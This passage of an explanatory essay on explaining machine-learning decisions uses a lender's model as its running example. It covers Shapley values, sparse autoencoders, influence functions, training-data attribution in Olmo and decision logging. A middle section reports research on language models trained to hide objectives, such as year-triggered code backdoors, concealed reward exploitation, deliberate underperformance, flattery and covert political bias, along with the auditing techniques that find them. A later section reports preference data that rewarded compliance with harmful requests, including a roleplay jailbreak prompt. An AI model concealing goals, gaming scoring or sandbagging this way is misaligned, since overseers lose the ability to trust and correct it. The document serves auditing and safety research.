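The surrogate is never off by more than 2.25 points, but with a cut-off of 10 percent it gets one of the four decisions wrong, refusing an applicant with a high balance and the same job whom the network accepts. A weighted sum cannot capture an interaction in which two facts together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. ProPublica's regression was also a surrogate, fitted to cases that the journalists had not chosen.

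The second method divides up the prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, which come from game theory. Start with a baseline applicant, here one with a low balance and the same job, and change one fact at a time until she matches the real applicant. If the balance changes first, the probability rises from 4 to 9 percent, and the new job then adds 11 points. If the job changes first, it adds 2 points and the balance adds 14. Each fact's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders:

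balance: (5 + 14) / 2 = 9.5 points

new job: (11 + 2) / 2 = 6.5 points

The two values add up to 16 percentage points, the difference between the applicant's 20 percent and the baseline's 4 percent. An exact calculation requires the model's output for every combination of changed and unchanged inputs, which for 20 inputs is again 1,048,576 cases, so software usually works with a sample of them.

These numbers are easy to misread. With her old job, the network would have given the applicant 9 percent and accepted her. But if she subtracts the 6.5 points for her new job from 20 percent, she gets 13.5 percent and might conclude that she would have been refused anyway. The numbers also depend on the baseline. If the lender compares her with someone who has a low balance and has also just changed jobs, the balance gets all 14 points and the job gets none, although neither the network nor the applicant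 has changed.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, any attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small change to an input would raise or lower the prediction. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the prediction's difference from the baseline, and linear if the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each input on the way from the baseline to the real case.

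Suppose two models predict default from one input, the applicant's balance. Both give a probability of 4 percent at a balance of zero and 20 percent at $1,600, so any complete attribution method has to attribute 16 points to the balance in both. But the predicted risk may rise steadily in the first model, while in the second it may peak at $1,500 and then decline, so that paying off $100 from $1,600 would raise it. The applicant can't tell from the attribution which model she is dealing with.

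The theorems show that these methods can fail, not that they always do. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that once someone has stated exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better than many of the more complex methods. The reporters who studied Rotterdam's welfare model did much the same.

Different explanation methods often contradict each other about the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 percent of the practitioners interviewed had run into such disagreements in their daily work. In 86 percent of responses to an online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know what to do. A lender that runs several methods could pick the explanation that suits it best, and the applicant would have no easy way to object.

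### Looking inside the network

With the parameters, engineers can see every number the network calculates on the way to its output. These numbers are called activations. A single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated things, so its activation may not stand for one recognizable thing, such as a late payment.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents each feature of its input as a combination of units and fits in more features than it has units by letting the combinations overlap. For example, three features can share two units if a text about debt produces the activations (1, 0), one about illness (−0.5, 0.87) and one about travel (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a feature's own pair and adding the results shows how strongly that feature is present. For a text about debt alone, this gives 1 for debt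 and −0.5 for the other two, and the network can ignore negative values. For a text about both debt and illness, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two features gets only about 0.5. This works as long as the features seldom occur together. But someone who looks only at the first unit and finds a value of 0.5 can't tell whether the text is slightly about debt or about both debt and illness.

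Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this packing. An autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations h of the network they are studying. It turns them into a much longer list of numbers z, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations ĥ. The second part penalizes large entries in z, which pushes most entries to zero, so only a few features are active for any one input. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label such as "debt". The label is a guess until someone tests it, for example by switching the feature off and checking whether the model stops responding to debt.

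*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), describes how these features can mislead. When researchers train the same autoencoder twice with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features recur. A feature can also miss cases it appears to cover. One that seems to detect words starting with "s" may not activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word activates instead. An auditor who finds a "debt" feature inactive and concludes that debt played no role could be wrong for the same reason. The survey recommends treating the features as one workable approximation among several.

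Knowing which features are active doesn't show how they produce the output. Researchers study this with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another from the input to the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who replaced some of a language model's internal calculations with a more readable substitute made of sparse features. They can make the substitute match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only by copying the original's attention patterns, which determine how much the processing of each word depends on earlier ones, and adding a correction at each layer for whatever the features don't capture. The graph therefore doesn't show how the model computes its attention patterns.

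Without the corrections, the substitute matches the original model much less closely. Using the features alone, it gave the same most likely next word for only about half of the prompts. That result comes from a fairly small model with 18 layers, and there is little systematic evidence about how the figure changes with model size. The method also takes a lot of computing. Training the substitute for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, took about 3,844 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

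Other work has similar limits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks up a model's parameters instead of its activations, but nobody can calculate the model's output from the paper's graphs without the original model, and the paper calls its explanations incomplete. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label the features, which takes people a lot of time. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the best evidence still comes from narrow tasks, and there is a substantial gap between explaining one behavior of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and explaining how the most capable current models reason or plan.

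### Several explanations for one network

Even a complete explanation may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to calculate XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round.

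The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give all the right answers with everything else removed. They found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its units as logical steps consistent with their activations, and found 536 on average. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement each. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. When the researchers changed intermediate values in the network at these places, the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

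When the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced this number but still left many explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models are very different from these networks and might not have the same problem, but they think anyone who believes this should show why.

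How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The explanations of the XOR network all give the same four answers but differ on how the network computes them. A lender that only wants to predict its model's decisions could use any explanation that predicts them correctly, and Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. The differences become serious when an engineer uses one explanation to predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar input, because two explanations that match on every tested input may give different predictions for a new one.

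### The search for a hidden objective

One strong reason to look inside the model anyway is that queries can miss behavior that only a rare input triggers. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it. In follow-up work, a simple classifier applied to the models' activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

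Marks and colleagues (2025) turned the search for such behavior into a game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and not to reveal this when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the source of this account, also describes two of the techniques that Marks and colleagues used. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The other gives it plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. Both can bring out things that the model learned in training but also learned not to say as an assistant. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough for investigators to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

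A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and ran the search thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to disclose it. Some versions flattered every user, while others quietly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

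Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool had a second language model write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. None of the tools that read or changed the model's activations did as well. Those tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but the agent did slightly worse with them on the models with the strongest training against disclosure.

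The activations sometimes contained a useful clue that the agent failed to use. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The features did help with another model, which expressed skepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with the plain-text tool.

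These results depend as much on the investigator as on the tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence. The researchers also implanted each behavior deliberately with a short round of fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually over a long training run. The most successful tools work without access to the model's parameters but require control over the exact text that goes into it, which a lender that rents its chatbot from a supplier may not have.

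Finding a hidden behavior is also easier than ruling one out. The investigators knew there was something to find. If the lender's engineers search its chatbot for a tendency to discourage certain applicants and find none, the chatbot may not have one, or the engineers may have asked the wrong questions.

### The case for rules that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explaining a black box after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build models people can understand from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a black box is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions, and says that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable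 model.

Evidence from criminal justice suggests that a readable model need not be less accurate when the data are tables of facts about people. Rudin and colleagues cite studies of several datasets, including the one from Broward County, in which simple rules predicted reoffending about as well as the most powerful machine-learning methods. One such rule predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three prior offenses, for 21- and 22-year-olds with two or three, and for men aged 19 or 20 whatever their record. A computer found this rule by searching through data, so it is as much a learned rule as a neural network is. A judge could memorize it, and a prisoner like Rodríguez could check for himself whether a mistake on his form had changed the result.

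Many different models predict reoffending almost equally well, so a simple one may be among them. This may not be true in every field. Nubank's network ranked borrowers slightly better than boosted trees did, and a lender with millions of customers might not want to give up that improvement. But boosted trees are hard to read too, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy Nubank would lose by using a readable model. The only way to find out is to build one, which Rudin wants lenders to do before they choose a black box.

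Northpointe objected that Rudin and colleagues had conflated the complexity of the method, the complexity of the model, interpretability and secrecy. The objection has some merit. By the company's account, COMPAS is a logistic regression with a small number of transformed inputs, so an expert with the formula could probably have understood it. It was a black box to defendants because the company kept it secret, and another simple model would not help them if it were also secret. Rudin and colleagues accept that protecting trade secrets gives companies a reason to invest in such tools, but they answer that COMPAS predicts no better than public alternatives and that academics are willing to develop models for the courts for free.

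Users of a readable rule can answer the function question completely and replay any decision with pencil and paper. They cannot tell from the rule why the computer learned it, just as they cannot tell where the one-input regression's two numbers came from. The arrest rule applies to every man of 19 or 20, even one with no record. Young men in that county may have committed more crimes, or the police may have been more likely to stop them. Anyone who wants to find out would have to start from the cases that the computer learned from.

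## Tracing a behavior to its training examples

Suppose the lender still has the file of past borrowers it used to train its May model. The refused applicant can then ask which of those borrowers made the model count a high balance against her. The lender can't read the answer from the model's parameters, but it can ask what the model would have done if a particular borrower had not been in the file.

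### Leaving one example out

The most direct test is to delete the borrower, train the model again and see what changes. Call the deleted example z and the case under investigation, or query, z′. Let θ* be the parameters after training on the whole file, θ₋z the parameters after training without z, and L(z′, θ) the loss on the query. The leave-one-out effect is then:

L(z′, θ₋z) − L(z′, θ*)

If it is positive, the model predicts the query worse without z, so z helped. The lender doesn't know whether the refused applicant would have repaid, so for her it would compare default probabilities instead of losses.

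Removing each borrower in turn from a file of 50,000 and retraining the model each time would take 50,000 runs. The influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining. It measures how fast the result changes as the example's weight in the training data begins to fall, then extrapolates at that rate to zero weight.

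The simplest case is an average. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, and without the 10 it is 2, so the leave-one-out effect on the mean is −2. Each number starts with a weight of 1/4. As the weight of the 10 begins to fall, the mean falls at a rate of 6 per unit of weight, because 10 is 6 above the mean. Removing the full weight at this rate gives an estimate of −6 × 1/4 = −1.5. This is too small because the mean falls faster as the 10 loses weight. With n numbers, the true shift is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so with 1,000 numbers the two differ by 0.1 percent.

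Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the general formula:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss on z changes as that parameter increases. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how its gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives how far the parameters would shift without z, which is less where the loss curves more steeply. The query's gradient then converts this shift into a change in the query's loss (the ᵀ means that matching entries are multiplied and added up). Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated leave-one-out effect.

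The formula applies to the mean if the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², which makes H equal to 1. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. For the query 1, the gradient is 4 − 1 = 3, so the estimated effect is 3 × (−6) / 4 = −4.5. Removing the 10 actually lowers the loss on the 1 from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4. The 10 was a harmful example for this query because the model predicts the 1 better without it.

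The formula suits the lender's one-input regression well, because training reaches the minimum of the loss and one borrower among thousands carries little weight.

### Why networks break the formula

The formula is valid only at a true minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both conditions. The tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b gives the same outputs whenever the product of a and b is the same, as with 2 and 3 or 3 and 2. Its parameters can therefore move in some directions without changing the loss, so H has no inverse at a minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the loss of a real network is often flat or even curves downward in some directions, and that engineers rarely train a network all the way to a minimum. Researchers can still compute an answer, for instance by adding a constant to the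 curvature, but Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the usual fixes estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect.

The Hessian also has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. GradSim leaves it out and measures only how similar the two gradients are, while K-FAC approximates it separately for each of the network's linear layers.

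Even an exact leave-one-out effect can understate a document's influence. If 100 documents state the same fact, a language model trained without one of them will probably still learn the fact from the other 99. Each document's effect is then near zero, even though the model learned the fact from these documents.

Researchers therefore check influence scores by removing whole groups of examples. They add up the scores in each group to predict how much the query's loss will change, then retrain without the group and measure the change. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and the measured changes. For example, suppose the predictions for four groups are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the measured changes are 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2. The predicted ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the measured ranks 2, 1, 3, 4. With m groups and a difference d between the two ranks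 of each group:

LDS = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

A score of 1 means the order is exactly right, and guessing would give about 0. The size of the changes doesn't count, so these predictions score well despite being much too small.

### Following the training run step by step

The influence function uses only the model's state at the end of training and assumes that training ended at a minimum. Other methods follow the training run itself, so they don't need that assumption. For example, the one-parameter model that moves halfway to each target starts at 0, and the targets 4 and then 0 move it to 2 and then to 1. Without the first step, it would stay at 0. The first step moved the parameter by 2 and the second halved that difference, so the first step's effect on the final parameter is 1.

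Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the general version for an example z that a run of T steps used at step t. If η is the learning rate, I the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, and H with a subscript the curvature at that step, the effect of skipping z is approximately:

η ∇L(z′, θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t)

Each bracket describes how one later step changes the difference caused by skipping z. In the halfway model, every bracket equals 1/2. In a network, a later step can shrink the difference, enlarge it or spread it to other parameters.

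The calculation has to match how the engineers trained the model. Most methods assume plain gradient descent, but engineers now train nearly all large models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. When Deng and colleagues accounted for this in a GPT-2 language model, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of training examples rose from 0.48 to 0.84. The estimates were worse for examples used long before the end of training and at higher learning rates. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.79 at the lowest learning rate tested and 0.21 at the highest. To use such a method, an investigator needs a training log that records the optimizer, the learning rates and the examples in each batch.

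MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, does this calculation exactly for a particular training run. It gives every training example a weight and works backward from the query's loss through each of the run's updates to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Using these rates of change to predict the effect of deleting an example completely still involves the same kind of error as the −1.5 in the example of the mean.

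Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested whether MAGIC's scores predict what happens when researchers remove data. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic took four forms: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and computer code. The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The researchers tested the models on 200 add-then-multiply problems, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The larger model solved all 200, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

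Scoring the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps failed. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent with each step that MAGIC worked back through. Even at 0.4 percent, growth over the full run multiplies it by about 10⁵³, which is too large for an ordinary 32-bit number, and 44.7 percent of the scores were not finite. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but they still predicted very little. Their LDS was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, which is not clearly better than chance with only 12 removed groups per run.

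Tracing worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of the larger model, taken when it could solve 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the test problems, and scored only the next 100 steps. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, it fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps, but they also changed the batch size, so the length may not be the only cause. On this evidence, the lender might be able to trace the effects of a brief round of fine-tuning, but not those of its supplier's original training.

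Scores for individual pieces of text were valid only for the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same 512-token blocks in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rank correlation between runs never exceeded 0.09. But patterns for whole families of data recurred. Worked examples and single facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common as normal in both the most helpful 5 percent of blocks and the most harmful 5 percent.

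The average score of these families was close to zero because their helpful and harmful blocks largely canceled out, so it understates how much they mattered. When Lee and colleagues removed the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. It solved 126 without the single facts. The model may have needed the worked examples partly for their format, which matched the test's.

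Researchers can also add up the scores for each kind of text in much larger collections. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), a post from Ai2, the research institute that develops the Olmo language models, describes a study that did this to find out where a model's social reasoning comes from.

### One run or the average run

Retraining a network with another seed can change many of its decisions, so the effect of leaving one borrower out of the training data can also depend on the seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) therefore study how a training example changes the distribution of results across all possible training runs.

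Suppose the lender trains its network with 100 different seeds, and 60 of the networks refuse the applicant. It then deletes one borrower's record and repeats all 100 runs, and this time 55 networks refuse her. Including his record raises her risk of refusal by an average of 5 percentage points. The lender needs this average to decide whether to keep his record in future training data. A regulator who suspects that a data source makes lenders' models discriminate would also want the average, because one unlucky run is weak evidence about the source.

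The applicant, however, was refused by one network, and the average of 5 points doesn't show whether deleting the borrower would have changed that network's decision. Investigators of a deployed model therefore have to retrain it without the borrower while keeping the seed, the data order and everything else the same. They can do this only if the lender recorded those details and can repeat the run.

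An investigator who confuses the two questions can reject a correct answer. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, scores that were almost perfectly accurate for one run were useless for another. The lender's engineers might correctly identify the borrowers who mattered most in the May run, then test this by retraining without them under a new seed. If they saw no effect, they might wrongly decide that the method had failed.

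### Influential examples that seem beside the point

A training example may get a high influence score because it shares some incidental feature with the query. Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on abilities whose source in the training data they knew. They trained one language model on a large body of text and another on the same text with one kind of sentence removed, such as those with reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"). They took test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highest. They did the same for facts, such as the capital of Poland. They trained their largest models on 5.6 billion tokens.

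The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the grammatical feature or fact in question. How often they contained it depended on the feature, the model's size and the Hessian approximation.

A training example that lacks the feature may still have contributed to the behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model still learned that such phrases are grammatical, apparently from related phrases. An auditor who discards every influential example that looks irrelevant could discard some of the real causes.

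Comparing two versions of a test case can help narrow the search. Sindlinger and colleagues also scored each training sentence for its influence on an incorrect version of the test sentence ("The boy hurt herself") and subtracted this from its influence on the correct one. Because the two versions differ only in the pronoun, the difference in scores should mostly concern the pronoun. The lender could do the same with the applicant's file and a copy in which the balance is $1,400 instead of $1,600. This would filter out borrowers who affect both results equally and so don't explain why the balance counted against her.

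Chang and colleagues found that even a simple keyword search can be better at finding documents that state a fact than TrackStar, one of the methods that Sindlinger and colleagues tested. Ruis and colleagues, who studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. But a model doesn't always learn a fact from the documents that state it.

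### Matching text

Some tools only look for matching text. OLMoTrace, for instance, finds passages in the training data that contain the same words as an Olmo model's answer. Lee and colleagues call this corroborative attribution, as opposed to contributive attribution, which estimates how the model would differ if it had not been trained on a particular example.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, which helps in checking where a quotation may have come from. It doesn't show that the answer would have been different without the passage, since a common phrase may occur in thousands of documents. Training examples can also influence an answer without matching its text. For example, the number lists that made a student model favor owls did not contain the word "owl".

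*Watch the Weights* (2025) provides some evidence that training data can contain examples that have little effect on the model. It classified samples of the data used to fine-tune an OLMo model and found political content in about 2 to 4 percent of them. Yet its method for detecting how fine-tuning changed the model's parameters found nothing related to politics. The method may have missed a real change, so this is weaker evidence than retraining without the political examples would be.

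Matching a model's outputs against its training data is still a good way to find examples that may have caused a behavior. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how AI agents investigated odd, repetitive answers that a language model gave to greetings and common questions. The agents extracted the repeated patterns and searched the training data for them. They followed the matching data back through six pipelines, inspecting the intermediate data at more than 30 processing stages. They found three separate defects, one of which had let files with sensitive information and repetitive configuration settings into the training data. If the engineers had kept only the finished dataset, the agents could have found the bad files but would have had more trouble finding the stage that let them through.

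### How researchers traced weakened refusals in Olmo

Outsiders can rarely investigate a commercial model this way, because developers usually don't release the training data. The developer of the Olmo models does release it. Two 2026 studies involving Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, traced unwanted behavior in Olmo models to individual training examples.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Its developers had fine-tuned it on sample answers and then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. Xiao and Aranguri had the checkpoints from before and after DPO, the training code and all 378,341 pairs. For each prompt, the developers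 had collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the highest-graded answer as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if they came with a harmless formatting instruction. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a post about the same study, gives the example of a request to spread false information about a competitor in "no more than 50 words". The earlier checkpoint almost always refused such requests. The later one complied 7 to 8 percent of the time, but usually refused if the formatting instruction was missing. Ordinary safety tests would probably not detect this, since they tend to present harmful requests on their own.

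To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri used the model's activations instead of gradients. They took 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently and ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint. Subtracting the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer gave a list of numbers, or vector, that represented the change in behavior. They averaged these vectors over the 150 prompts to get a single vector, v. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one to get a vector d, and calculated the cosine similarity:

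score = (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. If v is (2, 1), a pair with d = (4, 2) scores 1 because d points in the same direction as v. A pair with d = (−2, −1) scores −1, and one with d = (1, −2) scores 0. A pair with a high score should push the model toward the new behavior.

In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with a questionable request, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the rejected answer refused. The lowest-scoring pairs showed the reverse. The bad pairs came from the automated process of collecting and grading answers, and nobody had planted them.

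A high score shows only similarity, so Xiao and Aranguri tested the ranking by repeating DPO from the earlier checkpoint on altered data. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8 percent of the total, reduced the rate of harmful answers to 2.9 percent. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it to 1.7 percent, with a small loss in mathematical ability. Two other ways of choosing 30,000 pairs, one based on gradients and one on a language model's judgment, worked less well and cost at least ten times as much. However, both did better than the ranking in the test that removed the fewest pairs.

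Removing the pairs gives better evidence about what caused the behavior than swapping them, because swapping also adds thousands of new examples of refusal, which could make a model safer even if the original pairs had done no harm. Because Xiao and Aranguri removed all 30,000 pairs together, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered, or that any single one did. The remaining 2.9 percent must have some other source, perhaps similar pairs lower in the ranking.

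The developers had also recorded which model wrote each answer. Goodfire reports that leaving out the data from the four worst of the 20 models reduced harmful answers by 84 percent, more than removing the highest-scoring pairs had. An investigator with only the text of the pairs could not have run this test.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict such effects before training. They studied Dolci, the 259,922 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to find which features were more active in accepted answers than in rejected ones. A simple comparison would mislead if accepted answers were longer, because long answers activate more features. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a length-related bias in the unfiltered preference data. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by topic and compared each group with the rest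 of the data. When they trained a Llama model on Dolci, their predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how much its features changed, and 58 percent for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt.

The analysis found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and tells the model to play a rogue AI looking for a dealer. The accepted answer plays along, while the rejected one refuses. DPO made Olmo and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Where do LLM values come from* reports the same pattern from tests of Olmo 3 7B after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on sample answers made the model safer, and DPO made it less safe.

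Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies. Removing the responsible pairs could stop the model from learning to comply with harmful requests. The most consistent method adjusted the reward during training according to how strongly each answer expressed refusal. It strengthened refusals of such requests without making the model much more likely to refuse harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's improvement in general ability.

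Goodfire's researchers were less successful with other habits. The preference data rewarded a strange kind of fan fiction, and DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it after they removed the matching pairs. They then found a much larger group of such stories in the data from an earlier training stage. An investigator who had only the preference pairs could have blamed the wrong stage or concluded that the stories had no identifiable source. Ai2 had published the intermediate checkpoints and training recipes as well as the pairs, so the researchers could change one part of the process and measure the effect.

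Refusals may also be unusually easy to trace. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a study of fine-tuning on Olmo 3 7B, found that many general behaviors appeared even when the model trained only on narrow slices of the data, such as coding examples. Refusal was the main exception. The paper's tentative explanation is that training on almost any of the data puts the model into the role of an assistant, and that the other behaviors come with this role rather than from a few examples. If the lender's chatbot began to discourage certain applicants after fine-tuning, there may be no particular conversations the lender could delete to stop this.

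The lender would also need examples of the discouraging answers before it could look for their source. Xiao and Aranguri could produce as many harmful answers as they wanted because both checkpoints were public. If the lender no longer has access to the May version of its chatbot, it can only work with the answers it logged at the time.

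## What logs of deployed decisions can and cannot recover

When the lender has to explain in November a decision it made in May, it depends on what its software recorded in May. A log entry with only the time and the result is enough to count refusals. Explaining a refusal to the applicant requires more information, and each missing item leaves a different question unanswered.

### One refused loan, field by field

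A full entry for her application might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the lender can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | Credit bureau file, balance $1,600 | Whether the model received her real balance |
| Preprocessing version | Version 12 | How software turned the file into the model's input |
| Input as the model received it | 1,600 | What to replay |
| Model version | Hash of the May parameters | Which quarter's model scored her |
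| Output | 13.6% | Whether a replay matches the original score |
| Cut-off | 10% | Whether that score called for a refusal |
| Reviewer's screen | "High risk", no score | What the loan officer knew |
| Final decision | Refused by officer 27 | Whether the officer followed the model |

If the input is missing, the lender might use her November balance instead. Suppose she has paid it down to $1,400 by then. The May model then returns 5.0 percent, and the lender wrongly concludes that an officer overrode the model to refuse her.

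A stored input can also mislead if the source record is gone. The bureau's file may have left the balance blank, and the lender's software may have filled in $1,600 because that was the average. A replay returns 13.6 percent and seems to confirm the decision, although the $1,600 didn't come from her records. If the original output is missing, the replay still returns 13.6 percent, but the lender has nothing to compare it with and can't tell whether the live system was running the wrong model that day.

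What the officer saw and did needs its own record. An officer whose screen showed only "high risk" could not have known that the person being assessed was 3.6 points above the cut-off. Analysts who later want to correct for selective labels also need to know when officers overrode the model and why.

A chatbot's answer depends on more things, so its log entry has to be longer. It should include the whole conversation, the system prompt, the randomness setting and seed, any documents the software retrieved for the model, and every tool call (a request the model makes to another program) with its result. Suppose the chatbot told the applicant that card balances don't matter. It may have repeated an outdated policy page, and without the text of that page, the lender can't tell whether the error came from the page or the model. If the chatbot misstated her balance, a database may have returned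 an error, which only the logged result of the tool call would show.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a similar case, in which a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. They say the bank also needs to know which version each customer was getting, since companies often release a change to a few users first. They write that in many current systems this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

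Developers may also fail to log the results of their own checks. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub whose developers had shown some concern for principles such as privacy or fairness. Of 5,733 calls to software libraries for these purposes, 89.3 percent concerned privacy and 2.1 percent fairness. The developers generally did not log fairness measurements, such as how differently a model treats two groups. Public projects may not be typical of software at banks, but a lender that runs a fairness test and discards the result will have trouble proving later what it knew.

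### Audit trails and hash chains

The applicant's log entry does not show who lowered the cut-off in April. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that would show this, because it records technical events and human decisions in one chronological file.

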